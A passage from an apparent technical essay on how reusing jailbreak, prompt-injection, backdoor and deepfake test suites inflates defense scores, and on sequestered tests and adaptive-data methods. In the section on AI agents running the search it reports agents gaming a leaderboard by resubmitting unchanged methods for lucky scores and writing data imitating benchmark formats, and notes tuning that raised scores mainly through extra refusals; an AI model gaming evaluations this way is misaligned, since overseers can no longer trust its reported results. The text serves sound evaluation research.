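Using fresh test items for every defense would also solve the problem, but by Hubis and colleagues' formula, 1,000 rounds with an error of at most 2.3 points would take about 10 million items. Collecting a fresh set of attack families for each round would be impossible.

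### How much better the best of fifty looks

Picking the highest score creates a bias even without adaptive design. Suppose researchers test 50 defenses on the same eight attack families, and all 50 are equally good on average over all possible families. Each defense's score varies from family to family around that average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. For now, assume that these deviations are independent.

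Suppose 50 defenses all have a true average score of 70%, and each defense's scores vary across attack families with a standard deviation of 15 points. A defense's average over eight families then has a standard error of $15/\sqrt8\approx5.3$ points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning defense will score about $2.25\times5.3\approx12$ points above its true average, or about 82%. It will probably fall back to about 70% on a new set of families.

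More prompts per family won't reduce this bias, but more families would.

In practice, the defenses won't be independent. Many start from the same base model and use similar training methods, so they tend to do well or badly on the same families. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two defenses' deviations, the expected bias is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be if the defenses were independent. It is smaller because an easy family raises all the scores together, which doesn't affect which defense wins.

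| Number of equally good defenses | Bias at $\rho=0$ (points) | Bias at $\rho=0.5$ (points) | Bias at $\rho=0.9$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 11.9 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| 150 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Similarity among the 50 defenses offers less protection against inflated scores when they all derive from an earlier defense that researchers chose for its score on the same eight attack families. The luck that raised the earlier defense's score may then also raise the scores of all 50. Choosing among them would add little bias, but all their scores could still be too high.

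The calculation also changes if the defenses differ in quality. Suppose their true averages have a standard deviation of 5.3 points, the same as the standard error, and $\rho=0$. The top scorer among 50 will then score about 17 points above the group's average, and about half of that lead will be real. Choosing it is still right, but its published score will be about 8 points too high.

### When AI agents run the search

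AI agents can repeatedly test and revise defenses much faster than people can. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used teams of five agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including compliance with jailbreaks and prompt injections. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. It then read the other agents' results on a shared leaderboard and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents produced about 150 scored methods for each failure, while the backdoor review found 183 papers across eight years.

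In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents knew the names of the tuning benchmarks but never saw the test items. They submitted trained models to a separate evaluator, which returned an overall score and one score per benchmark. For each failure, the researchers also held out one benchmark and stored it under a separate user account that the agents could not read. The agents received no scores from it.

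The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they call it a validation set for that choice. Their final test was Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehavior in another. Choosing among the top three methods adds little bias, since the highest score among three equally good methods is only about 0.85 standard errors above their true level on average. The leaderboard's top method was chosen without the held-out benchmark, and it beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. This is good evidence that the search found real improvements.

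Keeping the files separate could not prevent all influence from the held-out benchmarks, because they are mostly public and each search began with a survey of the literature, including the standard papers and benchmarks for the failure. The agents could therefore copy techniques that had become popular because they scored well on the held-out benchmark. In one comparison on sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's stated belief, removing the survey cut the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. Each version was run only once, but the drop suggests that published work affected the results.

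Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the tuning benchmarks, in a different setting. The held-out benchmark for power seeking consisted of unused games from one of the tuning benchmarks. The jailbreak test comes closest to a leave-one-threat-out test, because its held-out benchmark contained an unseen jailbreak family.

In a further experiment, agents optimized against a single benchmark. One team worked only on Open-Prompt-Injection, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means it made the model worse. The 70.9% gain is much too large to be luck, and the agents had never seen the test items, so they had apparently found a real solution to one benchmark's version of the problem. Testing on different benchmarks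 was necessary to show how narrow the gain was, because more prompts from the same benchmark would only have confirmed it.

Chen and colleagues repeated this with jailbreaks, giving three teams one benchmark each. The teams proposed 1,188 methods, and each team improved on its own benchmark. But on three benchmarks the team had not used, each winning method changed the score by at most 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the improvement on a single benchmark came from refusing more often. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed a check for needless refusals closed 95.2% of the gap, while methods that passed closed 43.1%.

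In the main experiments, the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once, which helped, but the later part of the search may still have added little outside the tuning suite. In Petri audits for prompt injection, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 8.7 out of 10, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. For deception, the winner did no better than the middle method. However, Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, and they note that the small models may have reached their limit.

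They also acknowledge that the winning score on the tuning benchmarks is "biased upwards", because it is the highest of about 150 noisy results. Each benchmark has around 200 test items. With accuracy near 50% and independent errors, the luckiest of 150 equally good methods would score about 9 points above its true accuracy on one such benchmark. The real bias is probably smaller, partly because the agents' methods were so similar. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

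Some agents deliberately exploited the scoring. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format. Only the resubmissions worked, and just one reached the top three on its leaderboard.

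An agent can follow every rule and still adapt its methods to the suite, so catching cheats does not remove reuse contamination. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research may look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. An inflated held-out score could easily be one of them. Automation does have the advantage that a system can record every attempt, including the failures. Researchers then know how many methods were tried when they judge the best one's score, which nobody knows in a field of human researchers.

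Petri was the held-out test in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, but it became the tuning target in a later one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and optimize the Petri score directly. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri's auditor is designed to generate new scenarios, which makes it hard to fit particular test items, but training can still adapt to whatever the judging model rewards. An independent estimate of the improvement would need an audit that the agent had not optimized against.

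## Finding out whether a suite has been overused

One way to check a suite for overuse is to run the same defenses on new attacks and see whether their scores drop. A drop is hard to interpret, though, because the new attacks may be harder or of a kind the defenses were never built to stop. When researchers ran this kind of check on two of the most heavily reused test sets in machine learning, every model's score fell, but reuse seems to have contributed little to the drop.

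### Image test sets after a decade of reuse

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which researchers had been using for almost ten years. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources and followed the original labeling instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

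They divide such a drop into three parts. Let $A_S$ be a classifier's accuracy on the original test set and $A_{\mathcal D}$ its accuracy on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. $A_{S'}$ and $A_{\mathcal D'}$ are the corresponding accuracies for the new test set.

$$A_S-A_{S'}=\underbrace{(A_S-A_{\mathcal D})}_{\text{adaptation to the old set}}+\underbrace{(A_{\mathcal D}-A_{\mathcal D'})}_{\text{different images}}+\underbrace{(A_{\mathcal D'}-A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

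With 10,000 images, the sampling error is at most about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues couldn't separate the other two parts by looking at one classifier, so they compared earlier classifiers with later ones, which come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If that tuning had inflated the later classifiers' scores, they should lose more accuracy on new images than the earlier ones.

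Classifiers that scored higher on the original test sets lost less accuracy on the new ones. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early neural network, fell 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%, while PNASNet, the best performer on the original set, fell 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each additional point on the original set came with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images. The most likely explanation for the drops is that the new images were slightly harder.

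Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part, whose scores they see only at the end. Neither part should be harder than the other, so a gap between the two scores is a fairly direct measure of the effect of reuse. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little sign of a gap. The most popular competition scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores were nearly the same. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest such competitions, the gap was at most about one point. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable, and suggest that differences between the test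 data and later data may be the more pressing problem.

Part of the explanation may be that most models resemble one another. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. The pairs agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. When a new model makes mostly the same mistakes as the last one, testing it gives the developer few new chances to score well by luck. Mania and colleagues calculated that this similarity roughly quadruples the number of models researchers can safely test on ImageNet, provided they fix the models in advance.

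### Why a few attack families are different

These findings depend on test sets with thousands of independent items. The exceptions among the Kaggle competitions, which had large gaps between public and private scores, are the ones most like attack suites. One had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and another had a public set of 90 items. Roelofs and colleagues treat them as outliers, partly because scores on such small sets are noisy, and suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting. A suite with eight attack families is much more like the seven-person competition than ImageNet, however many prompts each family contains.

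Developers also know far more about the attack families than image researchers know about individual test images. Researchers can't design a classifier around 50,000 particular photographs, but a developer who knows that a suite includes encoded prompts can add a decoder in an afternoon. The decoder will help against encoded prompts but not against most other attacks. This kind of adaptation doesn't require repeated testing, so a low number of test runs wouldn't rule it out.

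The argument from similarity only partly applies to defenses, because similar defenses may all have inherited the same component that scored well by chance. Mania and colleagues also measured only image classifiers.

Rebuilding the suite is also harder. Recht and colleagues could return to the same photo-sharing site and look for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. There is no comparable pool of attack families, so a new suite will usually differ from the old one in more ways, and more of any drop in performance will come from differences between the attacks.

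### Audio deepfakes outside the benchmark

Research on fake speech shows what happens when the new test is very different from the old one. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for detectors of synthetic speech, and each speech-generating program counts as one attack. The 2019 evaluation set contains attacks that are absent from the training data, so it is already a withheld-attack test. The usual measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real speech flagged. Random guessing gives a rate of about 50%.

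Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, rebuilt twelve published detectors and trained them on ASVspoof 2019. They then tested them on In-the-Wild, a new collection of 17.2 hours of fake speech and 20.7 hours of real speech from 58 politicians and celebrities, taken from social networks and video sites. Error rates were generally 200 to 1,000 percent worse. Here are five of the detectors:

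| Detector | Error on ASVspoof 2019 (%) | Error on In-the-Wild (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST | 1.2 | 37.2 |
| RawPC | 3.1 | 45.7 |
| LCNN | 6.4 | 65.6 |
| MesoInception | 10.0 | 37.4 |
| CRNNSpoof | 15.7 | 44.5 |

On ImageNet, classifiers that did better on the original test images also did better on new ones. By contrast, RawGAT-ST's error rate was an eighth of MesoInception's on ASVspoof, but the two had about the same error rate in the wild. Müller and colleagues say this "could suggest" that researchers have tailored their detectors too closely to ASVspoof.

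That is possible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The team did not fine-tune the detectors' settings, so tuning on the evaluation set could have affected the results only through the published designs. LCNN's error rate of 65.6% is also worse than guessing. A detector whose good score came from luck alone should have an error rate of about 50% on new recordings. To do worse, it probably has to rely on a feature that marks fakes in ASVspoof but real speech in the new recordings.

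Researchers found one such shortcut in ASVspoof 2019. The length of the silence at the start of a recording alone separates real from fake speech almost perfectly, in both the training and evaluation sets. A detector that learned this would pass the withheld-attack test on its first attempt and then fail on recordings from the internet, even if the suite had never been reused.

Müller and colleagues also added the evaluation set to the training data of RawNet2, the detector that had done best on In-the-Wild. Its error rate there fell from 33.9% to 33.1%, a difference within the variation between training runs, so even training directly on the withheld attacks barely helped it detect real-world fakes. The suite would have been a poor guide to In-the-Wild even if nobody had reused it. All parts of ASVspoof 2019 use the same source of studio speech, and this probably matters more than which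 programs generated the fakes.

### Harder or different

A follow-up asked whether the new fakes were simply harder to detect. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, trained detectors on the new data as well as the old. Let $E(A\to B)$ be the error rate of a detector trained on dataset $A$ and tested on dataset $B$. With $D$ as the old dataset and $D'$ as the new one, the increase in error is

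$$E(D\to D')-E(D\to D)=\underbrace{E(D'\to D')-E(D\to D)}_{\text{harder}}+\underbrace{E(D\to D')-E(D'\to D')}_{\text{different}}$$

The new data are harder if a detector still does badly on them after training on them, and only different if training solves the problem. As a check, the team cut the ASVspoof recordings to a quarter of a second, which should make any detector's job harder. RawNet2's error rose by 33.4 points, of which 30.4 were due to hardness according to the formula.

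For In-the-Wild the result was the opposite:

| Detector | Increase in error (points) | Harder | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 78.2 | −1.5 | 79.7 |
| RawNet2 | 40.6 | −6.4 | 47.0 |
| SSL-W2V2 | 30.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 |
| Whisper-DF | 31.4 | −0.5 | 31.9 |

The formula may understate hardness somewhat. In-the-Wild's fake clips were cut from 219 longer recordings. If the team split the clips at random, parts of the same recording would appear in both the training and test data, which would make the new dataset look easier than it is. Even so, the difference component is so large that hardness is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

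This doesn't identify reuse either. A detector overfitted to a popular suite would also do badly on new attacks but well once trained on them, so reuse would count as "different", along with ordinary failures to generalize. The silence shortcut can't be responsible for these results, because the team trimmed silence from the start and end of every recording.

Later work gives more reasons to be cautious about blaming reuse. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, analyzed one fixed detector's results on fakes from more than 160 sources, paired with nine collections of real speech. Error rates were low for fakes made by programs from 2019 and 2021 but much higher for those from 2024. Reuse could contribute to that increase, since the detector's developers knew the older programs. It less naturally explains why real recordings of conversations,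 such as meetings and interviews, were consistently harder for the detector than recordings of people reading aloud.

Berisha and colleagues also describe the 2021 ASVspoof challenge, where the best system's error fell steadily for 42 days and then jumped above its starting level when the final evaluation began. Overfitting could explain the jump, but so could the new attacks, audio compression and recording conditions introduced in the final set. Kaggle's random splits avoid this problem, and the gaps there were small.

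By 2026, a detector trained only on ASVspoof 2019 could do well on In-the-Wild. In *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) trained a small classifier on four of the 24 layers of a speech model pretrained on 436,000 hours of audio. Its error rate on In-the-Wild was 4.9%, compared with 16.6% when the four layers were badly chosen. Since the training data and the benchmark's history were the same in both cases, much of the drop in earlier detectors' performance must depend on which features a detector uses.

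In-the-Wild has now become a tuning target. Beheshti and colleagues ranked the layers by their scores on six evaluation sets, including In-the-Wild, and then reported the final detector's results on the same sets. They acknowledge the problem and check for it. When they left out each dataset in turn, layers 6 and 19 always stayed in the top four. The other two choices were less stable, but replacing layer 7 with the most common substitute changed the average error by only 0.1 points. They also tested the detector on the development portion of ASVspoof5, which they hadn't used to choose the layers, and the error rate was 0.86%.

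Beheshti and colleagues used the evaluation portion of ASVspoof5 to choose layers, and their error rate on it was 11.03%. Reuse should have made this rate lower than the one on the unused set, but it was higher. They attribute the gap to adversarial changes by attackers, made to fool detectors, that appear only in the evaluation portion.

### A detector that fell from 1.000 to 0.000

Two guardrail studies from 2026 show how easily a change in the test can look like memorization, or hide it. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested its own small detector and several published ones on two sets of prompts. A prompt-injection detector from Protect AI had an F1 of 1.000 on the first set and 0.000 on the second. The paper calls this evidence of memorization and a complete failure to generalize to newer attacks.

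The first set has 50 prompts that a language model wrote for the project, including prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmless requests. The second has 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, part of a public jailbreak benchmark. Neves and colleagues label these 200 prompts only as harmful or benign, and the prompts appear to be plain requests with no injected instructions. A request for help with a crime is harmful but doesn't try to override any instructions, so an injection detector that doesn't flag it is working correctly. Protect AI's detector flagged none of the harmful prompts in the second set and about 1% of the benign ones, roughly what you would expect if the set contained nothing the detector was built to find.

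The 0.000 also can't be the best F1 at any threshold, although it is reported as that. The published error rates imply that about half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667. The zero must come from one fixed threshold. The detector's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.600, slightly better than chance. To test for memorization, the researchers would need new prompt injections, written after the detector's release and unlike the ones in its training data.

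GuardNet's own score fell from 0.92 to 0.71. There is a documented reason to suspect reuse, because the team compared successive versions on the 50 prompts and raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.92 by adjusting the threshold. But the second set changed the task for GuardNet too. Between version 3 of the detector and the final version, the best F1 rose by about 0.05 on both sets, so there is no sign that the gain was specific to the 50 prompts. With so few prompts, though, a few different answers are enough to change F1 by 0.05.

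### Removing the contaminated attacks

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small model that screens Russian and English conversations for attacks and harmful content. After training it, the team checked for leaked examples by searching the training data for text from each benchmark. They found overlap with 10% of the items in S-Eval, a set of attack prompts. These items were all in one category, whose jailbreak templates appeared word for word in the training data. When the team removed the whole category, recall fell from 0.806 to 0.784.

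It would be easy to conclude that contamination had added 2.2 points. But the model caught 99.6% of attacks in the contaminated category, which made up about a tenth of the set, and removing any category with such a high score lowers the average:

$$0.1\times0.996+0.9\times0.784\approx0.805$$

This accounts for the whole change, apart from rounding. It doesn't show how the model would have done on those attacks if it hadn't trained on their templates. Contamination could have added anywhere from nothing to the overall score, if the model would have caught 99.6% of them anyway, to about 10 points, if it would have caught none. Oblakov and colleagues note that the removal changes the mix of attacks. To measure the effect of contamination, they would have to retrain the model without the templates and score it on the same category again.

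Removing overlapping prompts is even less useful when a score is close to perfect. At least 27.1% of the Russian prompt-injection set overlaps with the training data, but the model missed only 4 of the set's 4,417 attacks, so removing the overlapping prompts barely changes recall. Oblakov and colleagues rightly don't treat this as proof that the score is sound.

They also reserved a set of 156 Russian conversations before development and scored the finished model on it once. The model missed 9.0% of the attacks, compared with 11.4% and 20.6% on two development sets, but it wrongly flagged 56.3% of the safe replies, compared with 4.3% and 19.3%. The reserved replies were unusual because they continued role-play from jailbreak attempts, and the team says the set can't give a direct estimate of selection bias. They also didn't record how often they had tested on the development sets, so nobody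 can check whether scores were more inflated on the sets they tested on more often.

### Comparing older and later defenses

The comparison that Recht and colleagues made between earlier and later classifiers can be adapted to attack suites. It needs some defenses that developers finished before the suite came out, because those can't have been tuned on its results. Suppose researchers run older and later defenses on both the existing suite and a fresh one, and measure the percentage of attacks stopped, averaged over families:

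| | Existing suite | Fresh suite | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses older than the suite | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Later defenses | 72 | 52 | 20 |
| Gain | 22 | 8 | 14 |

The later defenses drop by 20 points on the fresh attacks. The older defenses drop by 6, which suggests that the fresh attacks are somewhat harder for every defense and that reuse doesn't explain the whole 20-point drop. Subtracting the 6 gives what economists call a difference-in-differences estimate, and the remaining 14 points fit reuse contamination. Equivalently, the field appears to have gained 22 points on the existing suite but only 8 on fresh attacks, a difference of 14.

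The same calculation for AlexNet and PNASNet gives a gain of 26.4 points on the original ImageNet test set and 28.2 on the new one. The difference is −1.8 points, so there is no sign of overuse. AlexNet's developers also had access to ImageNet, so this compares a model with less exposure to the test set to one with more.

Calling the 14 points reuse contamination requires several assumptions:

- The older defenses really had no exposure to the suite. Many suites collect attacks that were already public, and an older defense may have been tuned on some of them. Its score of 50 would then be inflated too, and 14 would be an underestimate.
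- The fresh attacks are harder by the same amount for both groups. This fails if their authors developed them against current defenses, which would lower the later group's scores for reasons unrelated to the old suite.
- Both suites contain the kind of attack that the defenses were built for. As with GuardNet, a change in the task can produce a drop of any size.
- The scoring rules, attack strength and false-alarm rate are the same throughout.
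- The researchers choose the later defenses by date, or include all of them. If they choose the top scorers on the existing suite, part of the drop will come from their own selection.

The comparison also assumes that a point means roughly the same thing at different score levels. A drop from 50 to 44 reduces the odds of stopping an attack by about a fifth. The same reduction in odds would lower a score of 72 to about 67, leaving 15 points unexplained instead of 14. Using odds instead of points makes little difference here, but it can change the answer when scores are close to 0 or 100.

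Even if all these conditions hold, there are other explanations. If the existing suite leaked into the pretraining data of newer base models, the table would look the same without anyone having looked at a score. Researchers can test for this by rebuilding an older defense on a newer base model. If the rebuilt version also gains much more on the existing suite than on the fresh one, the base model is probably responsible.

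Developers may also have trained against attacks like those in the suite because real attackers were using them. The gain would then be useful in practice, but it would still be a poor guide to performance against new kinds of attack. Records of test runs would help distinguish this explanation from reuse. If the unexplained gap is larger for teams that tested on the suite many times than for teams that never saw their scores, reuse becomes the more likely cause.

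Another useful check is to test all the defenses on new examples of the old families. If the later defenses still score about 72, they haven't memorized particular prompts, and the 14 points come from something specific to those families. If they fall to the low fifties, the 14 points come from the old prompts themselves, and replacing those prompts may be enough to repair the suite.

For someone choosing a defense today, it may not matter much whether the gap comes from reuse, leakage or specialization. As long as the fresh attacks resemble future ones, 52 is a better forecast than 72 in each case. The cause matters to whoever maintains the suite, because restricting access to scores would reduce reuse but wouldn't help if the base model's training data already described the attacks.

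The estimate is also imprecise when there are few families. Suppose each suite has eight families, and the gain from older to later defenses has a standard deviation of 10 points across families. The standard error of the difference is $10\sqrt{1/8+1/8}=5$ points and the 95% margin is about 11, so a 14-point difference would be just enough to rule out chance. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin would be 16, and the same table would be compatible with no reuse.

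## Keeping the suite secret and limiting what each test reveals

The maintainers of a suite can hide its attacks and limit what developers learn from each test. Hiding the attacks keeps them out of training data, but it doesn't stop adaptive reuse, because a developer who sees only scores can still keep the changes that raise those scores. Limiting what each test reveals slows this down. It works well when a test has thousands of independent items, but much less well when it has eight attack families.

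### How a sequestered test works

In a sequestered suite, a third party keeps the attacks, runs the test and returns only limited results. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a long-running example called TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on detecting backdoors in finished AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held the test models and ran a public leaderboard. The page NIST's *Submission* sets out the procedure:

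1. A team packages its detector as a self-contained program and uploads it. The team never receives the test models.
2. The program waits in a queue. A minimum time between runs limits how often each team can submit.
3. NIST runs the program on a machine with no network connection. The program examines one model at a time and outputs the probability that it contains a backdoor.
4. NIST suppresses everything the program tries to write to its log, because a team could otherwise use the log to copy out test data.
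5. NIST posts the average score on the leaderboard and sends the team its counts of right and wrong answers at 101 alarm thresholds.

This protects the test models well, but 101 sets of counts give a team much more information to tune on than one score would. After the first round, NIST checked for overfitting by running detectors on a second hidden set. Several teams still met the program's target, and NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) concludes that they hadn't overfitted the leaderboard's test set. NIST also introduced new datasets throughout the program, so no single dataset had to stay valid for long.

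A limit on how often teams can submit may still allow many submissions. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), a public competition on the same problem, allowed five submissions a day on its validation set for 90 days, or 450 in total. On a set of 500 items scored by accuracy, combining 450 random submissions by majority vote could raise the apparent accuracy from 50% to about 78%. The organizers used a separate test phase for the final ranking, which avoided this problem.

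A leave-one-threat-out test retrains the defense for every fold, so the developer must submit the training program as well as the finished detector. From its ninth round, TrojAI required every submission to include a mode that relearns the detector's parameters from whatever models NIST supplies. The holder of an attack suite could use the same arrangement to run every fold without telling the developer which family was withheld.

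### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, keeps more of its test hidden. For its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, Maple and colleagues sent eight open models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They sent the requests both as written and after rewriting them with twelve jailbreak attacks. They excluded one attack from the results because of a problem with the automated judge. Across the other eleven, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The average rise was about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than on the plain requests.

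MLCommons doesn't disclose the twelve attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code or the judge's configuration. It publishes a grade and an overall change for each model, but it breaks results down by type of attack or harm only for all eight models combined. A developer can learn that role-play and template attacks worked best, with 35.7% of responses unsafe, but not how often they worked on its own model.

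Developers also couldn't tune against v1.0 by testing repeatedly, because they didn't submit anything. MLCommons chose the models mainly by download counts and gave their developers 14 days' notice. It plans to offer the benchmark as a service and will then need to limit repeated tests.

It tested only open models, partly to control who keeps the prompts. Testing a closed model normally means sending every prompt to its developer's servers, which would reveal the attacks to the company most able to train on them. The protection was incomplete because the open models ran on a commercial host, Together AI, which had to process the prompts.

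Maple and colleagues also try to keep the attacks from being tailored to the models under test. Some jailbreaks use a language model to write or refine their prompts, and the team chose each attack's settings by trying them on three models. A model that took part in either step could look unfairly weak, so the rules exclude it from the test. Qwen2.5-7B was tested anyway, although it had helped to generate one attack's prompts and was one of the three models used to choose settings. The team noticed this only after the test, and kept both the model and the attack. Removing the attack could lower the model's unsafe-response rate by at most ten points, and they calculate that its grade wouldn't change. But that calculation covers only one attack, and the model had also influenced the settings of others. For the next version, they plan to check candidate models against a recorded list of every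 model involved in preparing the attacks.

Secrecy gives limited protection here, because all twelve attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, and the 264 requests come from a public set of about 12,000. A developer who trained against every published jailbreak would probably have covered most of the attacks without knowing which ones MLCommons had picked. Hiding the selection is still useful because it stops developers from concentrating on those twelve. But a good score would be evidence only about known kinds of attack, which is all that Maple and colleagues say the benchmark measures.

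### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

The main argument for publishing a suite is that other people can find its mistakes. They can rerun the test, read the judge's decisions, and notice attacks that don't work.

On 859 responses labelled by people, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had wrongly flagged safe responses that often in the benchmark, even eight perfectly safe models would have scored about 38% unsafe, twice the 18.65% that MLCommons measured. So it almost certainly flags safe responses less often in the benchmark, perhaps because the labelled responses were unusually hard to judge. But outsiders can't work out its error rate in the benchmark, so they can't tell how much of the 7.57-point rise under attack is due to the judge's errors.

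Weak attacks are a similar problem. The three models that became safer under attack may have recognized the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or given encoded answers that the judge couldn't read. Maple and colleagues say their results don't distinguish between these explanations. If the prompts and responses were public, anyone could read a few hundred and form a view. The team also couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the papers that introduced its attacks, partly because those papers define success differently. That is a reason to want outside checks on everyone's numbers, including MLCommons's.

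The usual answer is controlled access. MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records, and lets authorized auditors and researchers examine them under controlled conditions. The secrecy helps prevent contamination, and it also keeps working jailbreaks for requests about weapons or child sexual exploitation from being published, where they could do harm and nobody could recall them.

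I would expect this to work if auditors are independent, can rerun the judge and can publish what they find.

So far, the only access Maple and colleagues report is a member organization's review of the attack code. That review is useful but not fully independent. Even a good audit involves fewer people than publication would, and some errors are found only because a stranger happens to look.

### How long benchmarks stay informative

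McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to measure how secrecy affects a benchmark's useful life. Their project, BenchRisk, scores 26 language-model benchmarks from 0 to 100 on several qualities, including longevity, which is how well a benchmark guards against becoming less informative over time. Twenty of the 26 scored 11 or less for longevity. AILuminate, MLCommons's general safety benchmark, scored 75, and the private version of the ARC-AGI puzzle test scored 52.

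These scores are based on a benchmark's practices, not on how long it actually lasted. A benchmark earns points for keeping its test items private and restricting repeated runs, and experts estimated how much each practice helps, so it is unsurprising that private benchmarks scored highest. McGregor and colleagues also looked at how quickly models passed human performance on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI set, but they say that seven benchmarks are far too few to draw conclusions. AILuminate and BenchRisk also share at least one author, which is a conflict of interest.

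Competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on ARC-AGI's private set over four years, and the benchmark's creators now suspect that the set is overfitted, which can happen even if nobody sees the puzzles.

McGregor and colleagues don't think every benchmark should be private, because open test items help researchers improve their methods. The case for secrecy is strongest when people will use the scores to decide what to deploy.

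### Thresholdout

A suite holder can also reduce what each score gives away. Thresholdout, the method that Dwork and colleagues propose for reusing held-out data, gives detailed feedback only when a defense does noticeably better or worse on the held-out data than in training:

1. The holder sets a threshold, such as four points, and a budget for the number of times the method may reveal a held-out score. It adds random noise to the threshold so that developers can't locate it exactly.
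2. For each new defense, it calculates the training score and the held-out score.
3. It adds fresh noise to the threshold. If the two scores differ by less than the result, it returns the training score. The developer already knows that score, and so learns only that the two are close.
4. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, takes one off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold in step 1.
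5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues tried this on random data, with 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features, none of them related to the labels. They kept features that happened to correlate with the labels in both the training and held-out data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary held-out set was over 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about four points.

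The experiment used less noise than the mathematical guarantee requires. To keep 1,000 answers within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 17 million independent held-out examples. The method evidently works with far fewer in practice, but the guarantee isn't useful for a small suite.

Withheld attacks cause a further problem for Thresholdout, which saves its budget only when the training score is close to the held-out score. The two scores are often far apart, as they were for Zaro's convolutional network, which is why researchers run leave-one-threat-out tests. Each test with a large gap would use up part of the budget, leaving only the noise in step 4 as protection.

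### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simpler rule for leaderboards, which is to report a new score only if it clearly beats the developer's previous best. If $S_t$ is the held-out score of submission $t$ and $\eta$ is the required margin, the leaderboard shows

$$R_t=\begin{cases}S_t \text{ (rounded)} & \text{if } S_t>R_{t-1}+\eta\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

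A developer whose change raises the score slightly by chance sees the old score again and can't tell that the change raised it. In the practical version, a submission gets a new score only if it beats the best one so far by a margin of one standard error of the difference between their scores.

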